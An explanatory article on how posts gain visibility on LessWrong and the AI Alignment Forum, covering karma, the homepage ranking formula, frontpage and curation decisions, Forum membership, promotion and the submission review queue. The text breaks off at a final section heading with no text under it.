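# Moderator curation and membership gatekeeping on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

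## LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the path of a post

LessWrong is a web forum about human reasoning and artificial intelligence. The AI Alignment Forum is a smaller, attached site for research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. One team at the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure builds and runs both. Anyone can read either site, and much of the public discussion of alignment takes place there, so which posts readers see matters to the field. Votes partly determine this, but much of the rest is up to moderators and a small approved membership. They decide whether a newcomer's text is published, whether it appears on the homepage by default, whether it goes out by email, and whether it reaches the Alignment Forum. Defenders think this selection is why the sites are worth reading, while critics think it is opaque and favours insiders.

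### Two sites, one database

LessWrong grew out of a group blog, Overcoming Bias, where Eliezer Yudkowsky and others began writing in 2006 about how to hold more accurate beliefs. In 2009 Yudkowsky moved to a new site, LessWrong. His near-daily essays, which readers came to call the Sequences, drew a large audience. He also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety, and many of the people he attracted cared about both reasoning and AI safety, so LessWrong came to host technical work on AI as well.

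Yudkowsky set up LessWrong as the property of MIRI, and the *LessWrong FAQ* (2019), which the site's team has continued to update, still names MIRI as the legal party to the terms of use. But the team that relaunched the site on new software in 2017–2018 runs it day to day, funded by donations. Most of the moderators are also developers, so the people who judge posts largely overlap with the people who write the code that ranks them.

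The Alignment Forum has a different ancestor, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which MIRI opened in March 2015 for technical discussion of the problems in its own research agenda. MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) describes these as problems of value alignment, that is, how to ensure that a machine intelligence pursues what its developers wanted rather than a proxy for it. The forum's scope was narrow and built around MIRI's approach to the subject.

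By 2018 the old site's scope looked too narrow. Raymond Arnold of the LessWrong team announced a closed test of a successor on 10 July, in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org beta*. He wrote that the old site was hard to maintain and hard for new researchers to join, and that people working in other paradigms needed to communicate with each other. He also thought a "semi-private forum" would best meet some of alignment researchers' needs. During the test, a handful of administrators invited the members. Anyone could comment on the LessWrong copy of a post, but only members could comment on the Forum's copy.

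One of the first commenters disliked seeing special marks and votes go only to people the moderators had approved, and asked the team to "at least hide our lack of worth from us". The same commenter rather liked the larger idea of LessWrong as a collection of special-purpose forums, and both reactions have persisted.

The Alignment Forum fully launched on 29 October 2018. Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, presented its design as a response to a problem most scientific fields have. Specialists want to talk to people who already know the background, but a field also needs a way for unknown people to enter and prove themselves. The team gave the two groups separate views of the same database, and the sites share code and accounts. Every new post or comment on the Alignment Forum automatically appears on LessWrong, but a LessWrong post reaches the Forum only when someone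 with permission promotes it. MIRI's old forum closed, and its contents moved to the new one.

The Alignment Forum is, in effect, LessWrong with most of the content filtered out. Anyone can still read and discuss an excluded text on LessWrong, but its author loses a particular audience and whatever standing comes with having reached it. Few people can post to the Forum directly. *Welcome & FAQ!*, which the team published in 2021 when the Forum was almost three years old, reported several hundred contributors, about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments, but only 50 to 100 members. It also mentioned an independent board, with representatives of major alignment organisations, that oversees major decisions about the Forum.

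### Karma and the weight of a vote

Every post and comment on LessWrong has a score, called karma. Readers upvote what they want more of and downvote what they want less of, and they can hold the button to cast a strong vote. A user's karma is the sum of what all their posts and comments have earned, and votes by users with more karma count for more. The *LessWrong FAQ* justifies this on the grounds that people who have earned the community's respect and trust should have more influence than new sign-ups.

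The exact scale of vote strength is set in the site's public source code. A commenter noticed that the FAQ linked to an old version of the file, in which an ordinary upvote could be worth up to 3 points, although the ceiling had been 2 since February 2020. The team apologized and promised to fix the link. Under the 2-point ceiling, ten ordinary upvotes from long-standing users can add 20 points to a post, while ten from newcomers whose votes count once add 10. Karma also gives users some moderating power. Users with more than 50 points can delete comments under their own personal blogposts (posts that are public but not on the homepage by default), and those with more than 2,000 can also delete comments under their frontpage posts.

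Alignment Forum karma is a separate score that only people with voting rights on the Forum can change. When one of them votes on a post that appears on both sites, both scores change, while anyone else's vote changes only the LessWrong score. LessWrong displays the two scores side by side, marking the Forum's with an omega, but the Forum displays only its own. Arnold wrote in the announcement that the separate score was meant to track more closely what technical researchers think. Readers who stay on the Forum therefore don't see how LessWrong's larger readership rated a post, which is presumably intentional.

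### What rises to the top of the homepage

Karma matters mostly because of what the homepage does with it. Since the relaunch, one formula has ordered the list of recent posts. The team gives it in *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW*:

score = karma / (age + b)^a

Here *b* is a constant that stops a brand-new post from getting an enormous score, and *a* is an exponent that sets how quickly the score falls as the post ages. The *LessWrong FAQ* likens the formula to that of Hacker News, a site where users submit and vote on links. The team's post doesn't give values for *a* and *b*, but in the Hacker News code shown in *How Hacker News ranking algorithm works* (2015), *a* is 1.8 and *b* is two hours. *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013), a fuller account, also describes other adjustments, including a heavy penalty for controversial stories once they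 pass 40 comments, which is absent from LessWrong's formula as the team states it.

This example uses the Hacker News constants, which may differ from LessWrong's. A 24-hour-old post with 100 karma scores 100 / 26^1.8, or about 0.28. A 6-hour-old post with 30 karma scores 30 / 8^1.8, or about 0.71, so it ranks well above the older post with less than a third of the karma. The older post would need about 250 karma to match it at that moment.

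If nobody votes on either post again, the newer post's advantage disappears after another eleven hours, when both scores are about 0.15. After a full day the older post leads again, 0.087 to 0.059, because the 18-hour gap matters less as both posts age. In practice people keep voting, and they vote on what they see, so a post that does well in its first hours can collect the karma to stay visible through the next day. A post that few people see in those hours has mostly lost that chance. Vote weights also matter, because with these constants doubling a post's karma lets it hold the same score until it is nearly 1.5 times as old.

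The team openly weights the Latest Posts list by topic. *LW Filter Tags (Rationality/World Modeling now promoted in Latest Posts)* explains that posts on rationality and on what the team calls world modeling get a small boost by default, as a reminder of the site's core values. A large language model (LLM), an AI system that writes text, applies some of the topic tags. The team added the boost when, in its words, "it seemed like AI content was going to eat everything". Readers can change these weights, but by default an alignment post with neither tag starts at a slight disadvantage to posts that have one.

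Since 2024 the formula has shared the homepage with a commercial recommendation service. That April, in *Take the wheel, Shoggoth*, the team called the formula the central means by which the site allocates attention, and regretted that it created a strong incentive for discussion to centre on whatever was newest. In early results from the recommendation service, a test group clicked on posts 20 to 30% more often than a control group, but the team found that the system was getting these clicks by serving the posts with the most clickbait-like titles. The team then required half of the recommendations to be more than a year old, 30% to be between 30 days and a year old, and only 20% to be newer. It kept these quotas even though clicks fell.

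Later in 2024 the team announced the outcome in *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users*. The "Enriched" list takes half its posts from the formula and half from the recommender. Readers who had never switched tabs were moved to it automatically. Visitors without an account stayed on "Latest", which uses only the formula, although the team planned to extend recommendations to them.

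It is uncertain whether this is still the arrangement in late 2026. The team described the tabs as subject to change and the new default as experimental, and it has since rebuilt the neighbouring stream of recent comments on the homepage. *LessWrong Feed [new, now in beta]* introduced a replacement for that stream in 2025, which later went into general release. In May 2026 a user asked in *How do you read Less Wrong* how other people kept up now that the stream mixed new comments with recommended ones from years before. This is good evidence that the homepage has become more personalised, but it concerns comments and does not establish which list of posts a logged-in reader sees first.

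If half the list follows the formula and only a fifth of the other half can be less than 30 days old, roughly six in ten places are open to recent posts, compared with nearly all of them on Latest.

### One post, from submission to the Alignment Forum

A hypothetical physics student has read the sites for a year and written her first post, which argues that a certain training method will not produce an aligned system. She has no karma, and nobody on the team knows her.

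LessWrong's moderators review a new user's first post or comment. If they think it is a poor fit for the site, they can reject it and move it to a section for rejected content. Once they approve a user, that user's later posts go live without a prior check. This approval is separate from the Alignment Forum.

The moderators also decide whether her post is a frontpage post or a personal blogpost, though she can keep it personal by not permitting frontpage promotion. They look roughly for relevance to the site's interests, lasting value, and an attempt to explain rather than persuade. More recently, an automatic classifier has begun making a quick initial decision, which the team says moderators then check by hand. A personal blogpost is still public, but most readers will come across it only if they have changed their settings, follow her profile or happen to see the discussion. Because of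 how the formula treats age, her post can miss the hours in which a new post with modest karma has its best chance of being seen.

If a post reaches the frontpage, readers vote on it, and moderators need not do anything for a while. They may later curate a post they think is especially good, which means selecting it for extra promotion. They choose only from frontpage posts and curate about three a week, according to the *LessWrong FAQ*. Curation puts a star beside the title and sends the post to a mailing list that had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025, more than half of whom typically open the email. Curation probably gives an unknown author a larger audience than any other single decision on the site can.

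Entry to the Alignment Forum doesn't formally depend on either of the previous two decisions, and any LessWrong post is eligible. *Welcome & FAQ!* describes two ways in. A Forum member or an administrator may notice her post on LessWrong and promote it, or she may submit it on the Forum herself. If she submits it, LessWrong publishes it immediately, but on the Forum it waits in a queue for administrators to review. If members keep promoting her work, the administrators may eventually offer her membership, which lets her post there without approval.

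Administrators must decide on each post submitted to the Alignment Forum's queue and give at least a sentence of explanation if they reject it, but nobody has to consider a LessWrong post for promotion or explain why it wasn't promoted. If a LessWrong post never appears on the Forum, its writer can't tell whether several members read it and thought it weak or none of them opened it.

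## How posts reach the frontpage and how moderators choose curated posts

Every LessWrong post starts as a personal blogpost. In *All of kave's Comments + Replies*, the moderator kave told a user that moderators usually go through new posts about twice a day and decide which belong on the frontpage. A suitable post can therefore be waiting for review, unseen by most readers, during the hours that matter most for its ranking, although the automatic classifier presumably shortens the wait.

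During the new site's open beta, authors could instead post straight to the frontpage, and moderators moved a post back only if it broke the norms. The team planned to tighten this as the site grew because it expected more users to otherwise flood the frontpage with posts of very uneven quality.

### The frontpage criteria

The three criteria in the *LessWrong FAQ* are broad relevance to the site's main interests, timelessness (not being about recent events) and an attempt to explain rather than persuade. Much of this wording is open to interpretation, so examples are more useful than definitions.

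A post is relevant if it is about the site's subjects, chiefly reasoning, decision-making and AI. For example, moderators have curated a post that works out what a well-known theorem about control systems actually proves. A post about who deserves respect in the LessWrong community isn't relevant, even though many readers would find it more interesting. In LessWrong's open beta guidelines, the moderators explained this with a story from the physicist Richard Feynman, who joined his high school's honour society and found that its members spent their meetings discussing who else was worthy to join.

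In the beta guidelines, the moderators wanted frontpage posts to be timeless. They meant the frontpage to serve as an archive as well as a place to practise reasoning, and a topic that interests people for a fortnight adds little to an archive. An explanation of why prediction markets can mislead the people who base decisions on them is timeless, since it should be about as useful in five years as it is now. The moderators' example of a post that isn't timeless was much like one about what a politician has been doing this week. An author can presumably start from the news and still pass, if someone who has forgotten the news would learn something from the post.

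The physics student's post about a training method that she thinks won't produce an aligned system meets the third criterion if she explains the mechanism, says where she is unsure and names a result that would change her mind. It doesn't if she turns the same argument into an open letter urging laboratories to drop the method. Under the beta guidelines, authors were similarly asked to be open about their beliefs and reasons, to make concrete predictions or bets where possible, and to prefer descriptive language to prescriptive.

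Announcements of events, courses and organisations generally stay on the author's personal blog. For this reason, kave kept Alex Flint's course announcement off the frontpage, although its subject clearly suited it. When Flint asked whether the team could change this, he was told that a frontpage post can end with an announcement, so he could write about the thinking behind the course and mention the course itself as a relatively small part of the post.

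The team also generally keeps divisive topics off the frontpage, which is almost a fourth criterion. A patient, timeless essay on abortion could meet all three official criteria and still stay personal for that reason. According to the beta guidelines, heated political topics spread quickly and can crowd out everything else, people find it hard to change their minds about them, and the discussion tends to follow the news. The moderators thought that people should apply good reasoning to politics, but that politics was a terrible subject for learning to reason well.

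### What a personal blogpost loses

While a post remains a personal blogpost, it does not appear by default in the list of recent posts. It also cannot be curated, so it cannot go out to the mailing list.

Frontpage status doesn't guarantee that people will see a post either. According to kave, a new post drops off the latest list if its first vote takes its score to zero or below. People who sort by date may still find it and vote it back up. But one early vote can matter because karma totals are small. For posts over the previous year, kave put the median at 5 and the mean at a little over 13.

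A new comment on a personal blogpost can also bring the post to readers' attention through Recent Discussion, the homepage's stream of recent comments. Moderators sometimes hide these comments from the stream when they feel that the conversation is becoming particularly controversial, political or unproductive. The team says it has nothing against such conversations, but it doesn't want to draw extra attention to them, and it especially doesn't want them to be the first thing a newcomer sees. A post can therefore lose visibility because of what other people write underneath it. The rule dates from Recent Discussion and may not have carried over unchanged to the feed that replaced it.

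The team exempts some of its own posts from the frontpage criteria. The criteria exclude news about the site, but the team frontpages announcements it believes everyone should see (the FAQ is its example) and some posts meant as a lasting reference on how LessWrong works. It openly calls these exceptions. They are hard to object to individually, since users need to know the rules. But they can give the team's account of how the site is run a default visibility that a user's criticism of it normally can't get.

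### The argument for keeping persuasion apart

The moderators defended the third criterion while the site was still in beta. They argued that people who get a platform soon start using it to persuade, and that persuasion rewards exaggeration and one-sided data. Because different people want to persuade readers of different things, each side has a reason to escalate, and a discussion about what is true turns into a conflict between groups.

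They conceded that the line between explaining and persuading is fuzzy and that much persuasion is fine. People sometimes need to ask others to donate money or to stop doing something harmful, and there would be little point in learning to reason well if nobody could argue about what to do. So they wanted to allow persuasion in one part of the site and have authors concentrate on getting things right in another.

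The problem with this argument is that the incentive comes from what the author wants, while the criterion mostly affects how the post reads. Someone who wants readers to support a treaty can calmly describe what will happen without one. That author has the same reason to leave out awkward data as the writer of an open letter, and the reader has less warning. A defender can answer that the calm form still matters, because an author who gives reasons and says what would change their mind gives critics specific points to test. This seems right where readers can check the claims, but it is less reassuring for long-range forecasts, which critics may have to wait years to check.

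A well-argued warning can be curated. One example is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues of how AI might develop over the following years, with two alternative endings. Raymond Arnold, whose username is Raemon, curated it, so it must have counted as a frontpage post. He admired its research and thought it was concrete enough for people to picture and dispute. But he also thought that having just two scenarios "comes across as more of a rhetorical device", as if it were meant to tell readers that they would end up in the bad one unless they changed what they were doing. He would have liked a third scenario about some other kind of problem, to get readers to think the future through rather than pick a side.

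Arnold saw that the text could work as persuasion, but he believed this was unintended and promoted it. His decision fits the wording of the criterion, which is whether a post *attempts* to explain. Moderators therefore have to guess at intentions, and they will probably guess more generously about people they know. Arnold had taken part in one of the exercises that informed the scenario, and he disclosed that Lightcone had done a lot of work on the project's website. He doesn't seem to have hidden anything, but a warning from strangers would have been a better test of how moderators apply the criterion.

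*AI 2027* is also an odd fit for the second criterion, "timeless", because it is a scenario with a year in its title. The choice makes more sense if the moderators expected its reasoning to stay useful after its dates had passed.

Policy proposals are harder to get onto the frontpage than warnings, because they are prescriptive by nature. A post about government licensing of large training runs could probably qualify as explanation if it discussed which dangers a licence would prevent, which it would miss and what it would cost. A post asking readers to write to their legislators before Thursday's vote on a licensing bill would not qualify, because it is persuasion and news, and perhaps politics as well. In general, a proposal fits the frontpage more easily the further it is from any upcoming decision. This protects the frontpage from campaigning, but it can also exclude useful posts, because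 an upcoming decision is often what makes a proposal worth reading.

Moderators can curate a post that advocates something. In early 2025, kave curated one on how to edit human genes to produce much healthier and more intelligent children, calling it a readable introduction to why and how this might be done and what work remained. The subject hardly seems neutral, but the post presumably qualified because most of the text explained the science.

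### How moderators choose curated posts

The team's early thinking about votes helps explain why moderators pick out posts. In the beta guidelines, the team compared karma to System 1, or fast, intuitive thinking, and the moderators to System 2, or slow, deliberate thinking. When thousands of people vote, no single voter has much reason to spend long on a vote, and most don't have time to think about where the site is heading, so the moderators were supposed to do that. At the time, moderators could also give posts extra karma, marked with a small star.

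Curation is informal. Moderators discuss posts among themselves and choose some for the curated section, and one of them explains the choice in a comment called the curation notice. Readers influence the process through their votes and comments, but according to the team's description they have no formal role in nominating or choosing posts. The notices use the first person singular ("I found this a clearer explanation"), so they are good evidence of what one moderator thought but weaker evidence of why others agreed or how many did.

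A curated post should seem to the team "especially well-written, insightful, instructive, or otherwise important". Any one of these is enough, and the last could cover almost anything, so it would be difficult to show that a particular choice broke the rule. The only firm restriction is that the post must be on the frontpage, which in practice almost always excludes organisational announcements and news that won't matter in a few years.

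The stated rate of about three curated posts a week comes to roughly 156 a year. The homepage's curated section shows the three most recent, so at that rate each post stays there for about a week.

It is harder to establish whether the team still curates three posts a week in 2026. The best available check is indirect. LessWrong (2022) launched a podcast in June of that year that narrates every curated post along with other popular ones, and a podcast directory counted 1,030 episodes up to 5 October 2026, or about 4.6 a week over 224 weeks. If the podcast has narrated every curated post throughout, moderators have curated at most about 4.6 a week on average. That is consistent with three a week, with the other 1.6 episodes being popular posts that weren't curated, but it is equally consistent with two. An average over four years could also hide a change in the last year. The figure of three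 a week therefore still comes from the team's own statement rather than an independent count.

Moderators have continued to curate posts. *Open Thread Winter 2025/26*, a thread for introductions and short remarks, recommends recent curated posts to anyone who wants to explore the community further. In *Benito's Shortform Feed*, Benito described a profile page feature that shows each of a user's posts as a small diamond. The diamonds are gold or brown for posts that moderators have curated or that have passed the site's annual review, and green for other posts, with darker shades for more karma.

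### How many people a curated post reaches

The team's January 2025 mailing list figures imply over 15,000 opens per curated post. Three posts a week would bring over 45,000 opens, but largely from the same people.

Opens are also an imprecise measure of how many people read a post. Mailing services usually record an open when the recipient's email program loads a tiny invisible image. Some programs load images automatically, even if nobody looks at the message, and others block them, so a person can read the whole email without being counted. The team doesn't explain in the FAQ how it arrived at its figure. People who do open the email may look at it for only ten seconds, and LessWrong posts are often long, so the number who read to the end could be much smaller than 15,000.

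Curated posts also reach listeners through the podcast *LessWrong (Curated & Popular)*. It includes all posts with 125 or more karma too, so readers can get a post narrated by voting for it, whatever the moderators think. That threshold is 25 times kave's median of 5. A second feed covers posts with 30 or more karma.

This second route seems to let the podcast cover a wider range of subjects than curation does. One episode, over fifty minutes long, narrates a post about the site itself, *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (habryka, 2025), which announced a three-year ban on a long-standing commenter. Another, from October 2026, is about how much to worry about a leak of pneumonic plague from a laboratory in Siberia, which sounds like news. Both posts more likely qualified through votes than through curation, although the episode listings don't show which route a post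 took. The listings also don't give audience figures, and the 74 ratings in the podcast directory are weak evidence of how many people listen.

None of these numbers separates the readers whom curation brought from those who would have found the post anyway.

### The reasons moderators give

Seven curation notices, apparently all from 2025, give some idea of what moderators look for. The sample is small, under 5% of a year's curated posts at the stated rate, and it isn't random, since the notices come from three moderators' recent comments. Arnold wrote four of them, so the sample largely reflects his taste.

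| Subject of the post | Moderator | Main reason for curating it | Reservation or open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Raemon | Well researched, and concrete enough to dispute | Needed a third scenario |
| How far to trust researchers' opinions on strategy | Raemon | An important point, with the author as his own example | How should anyone evaluate such opinions? |
| An experimental result in alignment | Raemon | One of the more interesting results in a while | Finding a pattern inside a model doesn't tell us what it means |
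| Bottlenecks, and useful work that doesn't address them | Raemon | A clearer explanation than he had before | Does a given field have one central bottleneck? |
| Gene editing | kave | A readable introduction to an important approach | Slightly too narrow for its title |
| Problems with prediction markets | A third moderator | Explains the difficulties of a key idea | Commenters disputed parts of it |
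| A theorem with a misleading name | A third moderator | A straightforward clarification | What about the later work that relies on the theorem? |

Moderators curated four of the seven posts, those on bottlenecks, gene editing, prediction markets and the theorem, mainly because they explain something well. They chose *AI 2027* and the alignment result mainly for the interest or quality of the new work, and the post on strategic opinions because its point mattered. Some notices fit more than one description, so another reader might sort them a little differently. But of the criteria in the official standard, moderators relied more on "instructive" than on "well-written", and they rarely mentioned the writing except for its clarity.

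No moderator in the sample cites a post's karma or its author's reputation as a reason for curating it, but either could still play a part. A moderator who noticed a post because it had 200 karma, or because a friend wrote it, would have no particular reason to mention this in a note about the post's merits. To find out whether an equally clear explanation by an unknown author would have had the same chance, one would need to compare the chosen posts with the near misses, but moderators don't write notices for posts they pass over.

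The last column of the table shows that every notice includes a criticism, an unanswered question or a pointer to disagreement, which is more than one would expect if moderators were simply endorsing what they promote. A member of the team has compared promoting a post to upvoting it rather than agreeing with it, and LessWrong has separate votes for these on comments. Arnold's notice for *AI 2027* fits that comparison well. He gave only a bit over a 50% chance that current trends would continue and the obvious approaches to advanced AI would basically work, and he mentioned recent posts that argued the opposite. The gene-editing notice fits less well, because it begins with kave's own view that genetically enhanced humans are the best guess for how humanity survives existential risks, and only then discusses the post's merits.

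## How Alignment Forum membership and promotion work

Only LessWrong's moderators can curate a post, but moderators and Alignment Forum members both decide what appears on the Forum. A member can promote another user's LessWrong comment to the Forum without anyone else's approval. The Forum's content therefore depends on who its members are and how many of them use this power.

### What a member can do

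Members can post without review, promote other people's work, and cast votes that count towards Alignment Forum karma. Voting is the least exclusive of these powers, because some non-members have it too. *Announcing AlignmentForum.org beta* said that a LessWrong user would get voting rights, though not necessarily posting rights, once an administrator had moved one of their comments to the Forum. A reply beneath the AI Alignment Forum's launch FAQ, from October 2018, confirmed that a single promoted text was enough.

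| | Member | Non-member with promoted content | Other LessWrong user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can post and comment on the Forum without review | Yes | No | No |
| Can reply there to comments on their own promoted content | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can change Forum karma by voting | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can promote other people's content | Yes | No | No |
| Can submit content for review | Has no need to | Yes | Yes |

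*Welcome & FAQ!* compares a member to a curator and gives the power to promote other people's content as one reason for the high bar to membership. An administrator made the same comparison in 2021 and added that most people with posts on the Forum weren't members. The Forum's own figures support this. It had several hundred contributors at the time, and if that means at least 300, no more than a third could have been members. He thought the closest academic equivalents were a journal's editors and reviewers, or a conference's committee. On this view, it is as respectable to post on the Forum without being a member as it is to publish in a journal without editing it.

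The comparison works for promotion but less well for posting. Membership also lets people post their own work without review, which many researchers would like even though they don't want to select other people's posts. The team could presumably grant the two powers separately. It already gives some people votes without posting rights, and for a time it seems to have let most members promote comments but not other people's posts. A member who could post freely but promote nothing would need less of the administrators' trust. But this would add another rank for somebody to administer, and the site's ranks annoyed one of its first commenters.

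### How many members there are

The team's most recent published membership figure seems to be the 2021 FAQ's 50 to 100, which the AI Alignment Forum's site still gives in late 2026. The launch FAQ gave the same range and added that the number would grow "rarely and slowly". Both FAQs could have been right, since membership could almost double and stay within that range. It is also possible that nobody counted again in 2021.

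The page is also an unreliable source of current information. Readers told the team that its list of introductory reading was badly out of date and had nothing on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. A team member agreed and said he had been meaning to update it for a while, but the page still recommends the same four series of posts. The team may well not have updated the membership figure either, especially as nobody complained about it.

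In 2018 the team wrote that existing websites didn't suit discussion among "the 50-100 people working in the field", and it gave the same range for the Forum's membership. The members were therefore supposed to be more or less the whole field. By 2021 the Forum had far more contributors than a membership of that size could include. The team by then described the bar for membership as higher than working on alignment professionally, even for people "doing really great work".

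### How people become members

At launch, the team planned to recruit a moderator from each of four organisations: MIRI, the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. These moderators would be able to invite members, because the team reasoned that they would know the researchers around them much better than the site's designers could. The team promised to add the moderators' names to the launch FAQ once it had confirmed them, but the FAQ lists none.

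Regular LessWrong contributors and full-time researchers in neighbouring fields could also fill in an application form. An administrator later explained that the team didn't answer applications but consulted them when deciding whom to invite. Applicants were told on the form that the Forum accepted very few new members, and were encouraged to post on LessWrong. The wording was not clear enough to prevent a public dispute in 2021, when a doctoral student complained about applying repeatedly and hearing nothing.

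Applications sometimes succeeded. Another administrator went through a batch of old ones shortly before participants in MIRI's summer programme were due to spend a day writing posts, and approved three or four people. One newly approved user asked him why he had approved them, partly because other people had been asking how to get in. The administrator said people usually got in by writing good LessWrong comments that were then promoted, by doing alignment work he recognised and thought was good, or by coming to an event whose attendees the team thought should be members.

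Only the first of these ways is much use to the hypothetical physics student. It is slow, but she can start today without knowing anybody. She would have to get into an event before she could be invited through it, and an administrator can't recognise her name until he has come across her work.

The same administrator said he expected to judge candidates by reading through their comments on Forum posts and asking himself, "would I reliably promote content like this?" Sometimes he could also check whether he had in fact been promoting those comments. This is a sensible test for the right to post without review, because if an administrator approves everything a person writes, reviewing it only delays publication.

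A candidate's comments are a less direct test of whether they should choose what other people read. A researcher could write excellent comments and then promote only work from their own school of thought. The two abilities are somewhat related, since commenting well on someone else's post usually requires judging it well. But if the bar is high because members can promote posts, one would expect the administrators to look at how candidates judge a range of work, including work they disagree with. Candidates can't yet promote anything, so they have no record of promotions to examine, though the posts they have suggested or recommended might give some idea of their judgment.

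The administrator also admitted that he found it hard to articulate what made a comment helpful or insightful, so candidates can learn what question he asks but not how he decides the answer. The closest thing to a public standard is the rule of thumb in both FAQs that a thought is welcome on the Forum if its author would raise it with a colleague in the lab or someone at a research workshop. Candidates can infer from this roughly what subjects and level of detail to aim for, but very little about how good their work has to be. *Welcome & FAQ!* adds that the team was likely to offer membership only after several existing members were excited to see a person's work, which makes the outcome depend less on one administrator's taste.

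### Promotion from LessWrong

Suppose the physics student posts on LessWrong and a member thinks her post belongs on the Forum. The member can promote it or press a button that suggests it to the administrators. If it is promoted, she keeps full ownership, can answer comments on it on the Forum, and can now vote there. She still can't comment freely under other people's posts on the Forum, but she can comment on the LessWrong copy and hope that someone promotes her comment.

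The rules on who may promote a post have varied, or at least the team's descriptions of them have. In 2019 an administrator explained that any member could promote a comment, but only eight people could promote a post by a non-member. Three of the eight, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI and Rohin Shah of CHAI, had written series of posts that the Forum opened with. Other members could only suggest a post, and one administrator usually processed the suggestions and had the final say. Both FAQs describe members' power more broadly, as covering any post or comment. In 2021 a member wrote that he used the suggestion button when he wasn't confident enough to decide unilaterally, which implies that by then he could have promoted the post himself.

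Comments can also reach the Forum through replies. When a member wrote a Forum reply to a comment that was only on LessWrong, the software moved the original comment to the Forum too, presumably so that readers could follow the exchange. The administrator's impression in 2019 was that most comments by non-members got there this way. A comment's presence on the Forum therefore often shows only that a member replied to it, possibly to point out a mistake.

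Administrators can also remove content from the Forum, including what members write. For example, a 2019 post reproduced a debate among well-known AI researchers about whether advanced AI would tend to seek power. A member commented that perhaps anyone stupid enough to argue in a certain way wasn't smart enough to build anything dangerous, and an administrator moved the comment so that it appeared only on LessWrong.

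He thought there was a valid objection behind the remark. But many approaches to alignment look fundamentally flawed to people working on other approaches, he wrote, and if everyone sniped at everyone else's, the Forum couldn't keep them all. He wanted people to make such objections at length in a place meant for them, rather than under every post on a rival approach. The member agreed, and said he hadn't intended the comment for the Forum and hadn't paid much attention to how the two sites shared content. Members can skip review but are still subject to moderation afterwards.

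### Who does the promoting

In 2021 one member was surprised when an administrator compared members to curators. The member had occasionally promoted comments, but never a post other than his own, and he didn't think members promoted much. The administrator replied that, as far as he could tell, a few users did almost all of the promoting. He still thought the bar for membership should be high, because any member could start promoting a lot at any time.

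He gave no figures, and the remark is now about five years old, but he helped run the site, so he was in a good position to know. He also had little reason to exaggerate, since the remark weakens the comparison with curators. Most members seem to have been authors who happened to have curators' powers.

For a non-member, the number of active promoters matters much more than the number of members. Suppose, for illustration, that each promoter independently has a 20% chance of opening any given post. With 50 active promoters, almost every post would be opened by at least one of them. With five, the chance that none of them opens a given post is 0.8^5, or about 33%. An obscure post's real chance of being opened is probably lower, because promoters are likely to open the same popular posts and overlook the same unpopular ones.

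Promotion also depends on the promoters' habits. One of the eight people who could move posts in 2019 wrote that he did it "pretty haphazardly" and wasn't sure he had ever promoted a post he didn't know about before it was posted. If the others worked the same way, an author who had shown a draft to a promoter had a large advantage over an equally good author who hadn't.

That admission was a response to a non-member who complained in 2019 about how the Forum represented his work. Someone had promoted his post comparing decision theories (formal accounts of how an agent should choose), but no one had promoted three other texts that he thought were more relevant to the Forum. One was about deliberation, and the other two were questions about iterative approaches to alignment and coordination on AI projects. He worried that people who visited his Forum profile would draw conclusions about his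 alignment work from an arbitrary part of it.

He wanted the team to explain how it chose what to promote or to give him more control over it, and said he was willing to apply for membership if necessary. Failing that, he wanted all his promoted content taken off the Forum. He also asked whether, when a post of his wasn't promoted, every moderator had read it and decided against it, or they had been busy and missed it. An administrator thought the second was more likely and accepted that the team could probably do better.

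This complaint is unusual because the writer objected to being partly included. Readers interested in a researcher with nothing on the Forum have to look elsewhere, but a single promoted post makes the researcher's profile look complete. Readers then have no particular reason to suspect that better or more relevant posts exist on LessWrong. The more selective the Forum claims to be, the more natural it is to assume that the researcher's best posts are already there.

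### The review queue

Since August 2021, non-members have been able to submit texts to the Alignment Forum's review queue. The team promises a decision within three days and at least a sentence explaining any rejection. The text stays on LessWrong whatever the administrators decide, and its author can still edit it there.

The administrator who proposed this arrangement had been wary of queues because he thought people resented spending dozens of hours on a piece of writing and only then learning that nobody would publish it. Immediate publication on LessWrong was meant to give authors some readers and feedback even if the Forum turned them down. It also lets administrators see the response before deciding. According to *Welcome & FAQ!*, a submission that several members are already discussing on LessWrong is likely to be a good fit. An administrator still has to consider submissions that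 get little discussion.

A complete newcomer's post may not be published immediately, as promised. The notices about the queue don't mention LessWrong's check on a new user's first post. If that check also applies to Forum submissions, the student might have to pass two reviews by the same team, and the first review could use up some of the three days.

The queue addresses part of the 2019 complaint. Non-members can now submit the work they think is most relevant, and they no longer have to guess whether anyone has looked at it. For a text already on LessWrong, they have to contact the team by chat or email instead. The FAQ gives no deadline for a reply and doesn't specify whether authors can have promoted content removed from the Forum.

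A single sentence of explanation might tell the student that her post is off topic, but it is unlikely to identify the flawed step in her argument. The planners of *An Alignment Journal*, a proposed journal for alignment research, describe feedback on preprints, technical reports and forums such as this one as "extremely uneven and illegible", and say expert reviewers often look closely at only the most popular work. They have their own journal to promote, but the queue was never designed to provide close expert review.

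In August 2026, the notice that the AI Alignment Forum showed to non-members still included both promises, the three-day limit and the one-sentence minimum. Bloom's *AF Non Member Submission Success*, the message authors see after submitting, gives the same three-day limit, and a later edit added that they can find their pending submissions on their profile page. An author can therefore tell when a decision on her own work is late. The team doesn't seem to publish how many submissions it receives, how many it accepts or how long its decisions take, so outsiders can't tell how often decisions are late.

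The team may not have met the deadline consistently. Before the queue existed, an administrator described a period when nobody was actively promoting content or adding members, and in 2021 a moderator told an applicant that nobody was responsible for adding members. When a user suggested that members could help review submissions, the administrator behind the proposal preferred that the team do it first and perhaps involve volunteers some months later. The current notices don't mention volunteers, so meeting the three-day deadline probably still depends on a few staff who have other jobs.

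However, he also said he would reverse the change if the team turned out to lack the capacity for it. Five years later he hasn't, which is weak evidence that the workload has been manageable. The evidence is weak partly because the team doesn't regularly update the Forum's pages when they become inaccurate.

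## The case for strict selection

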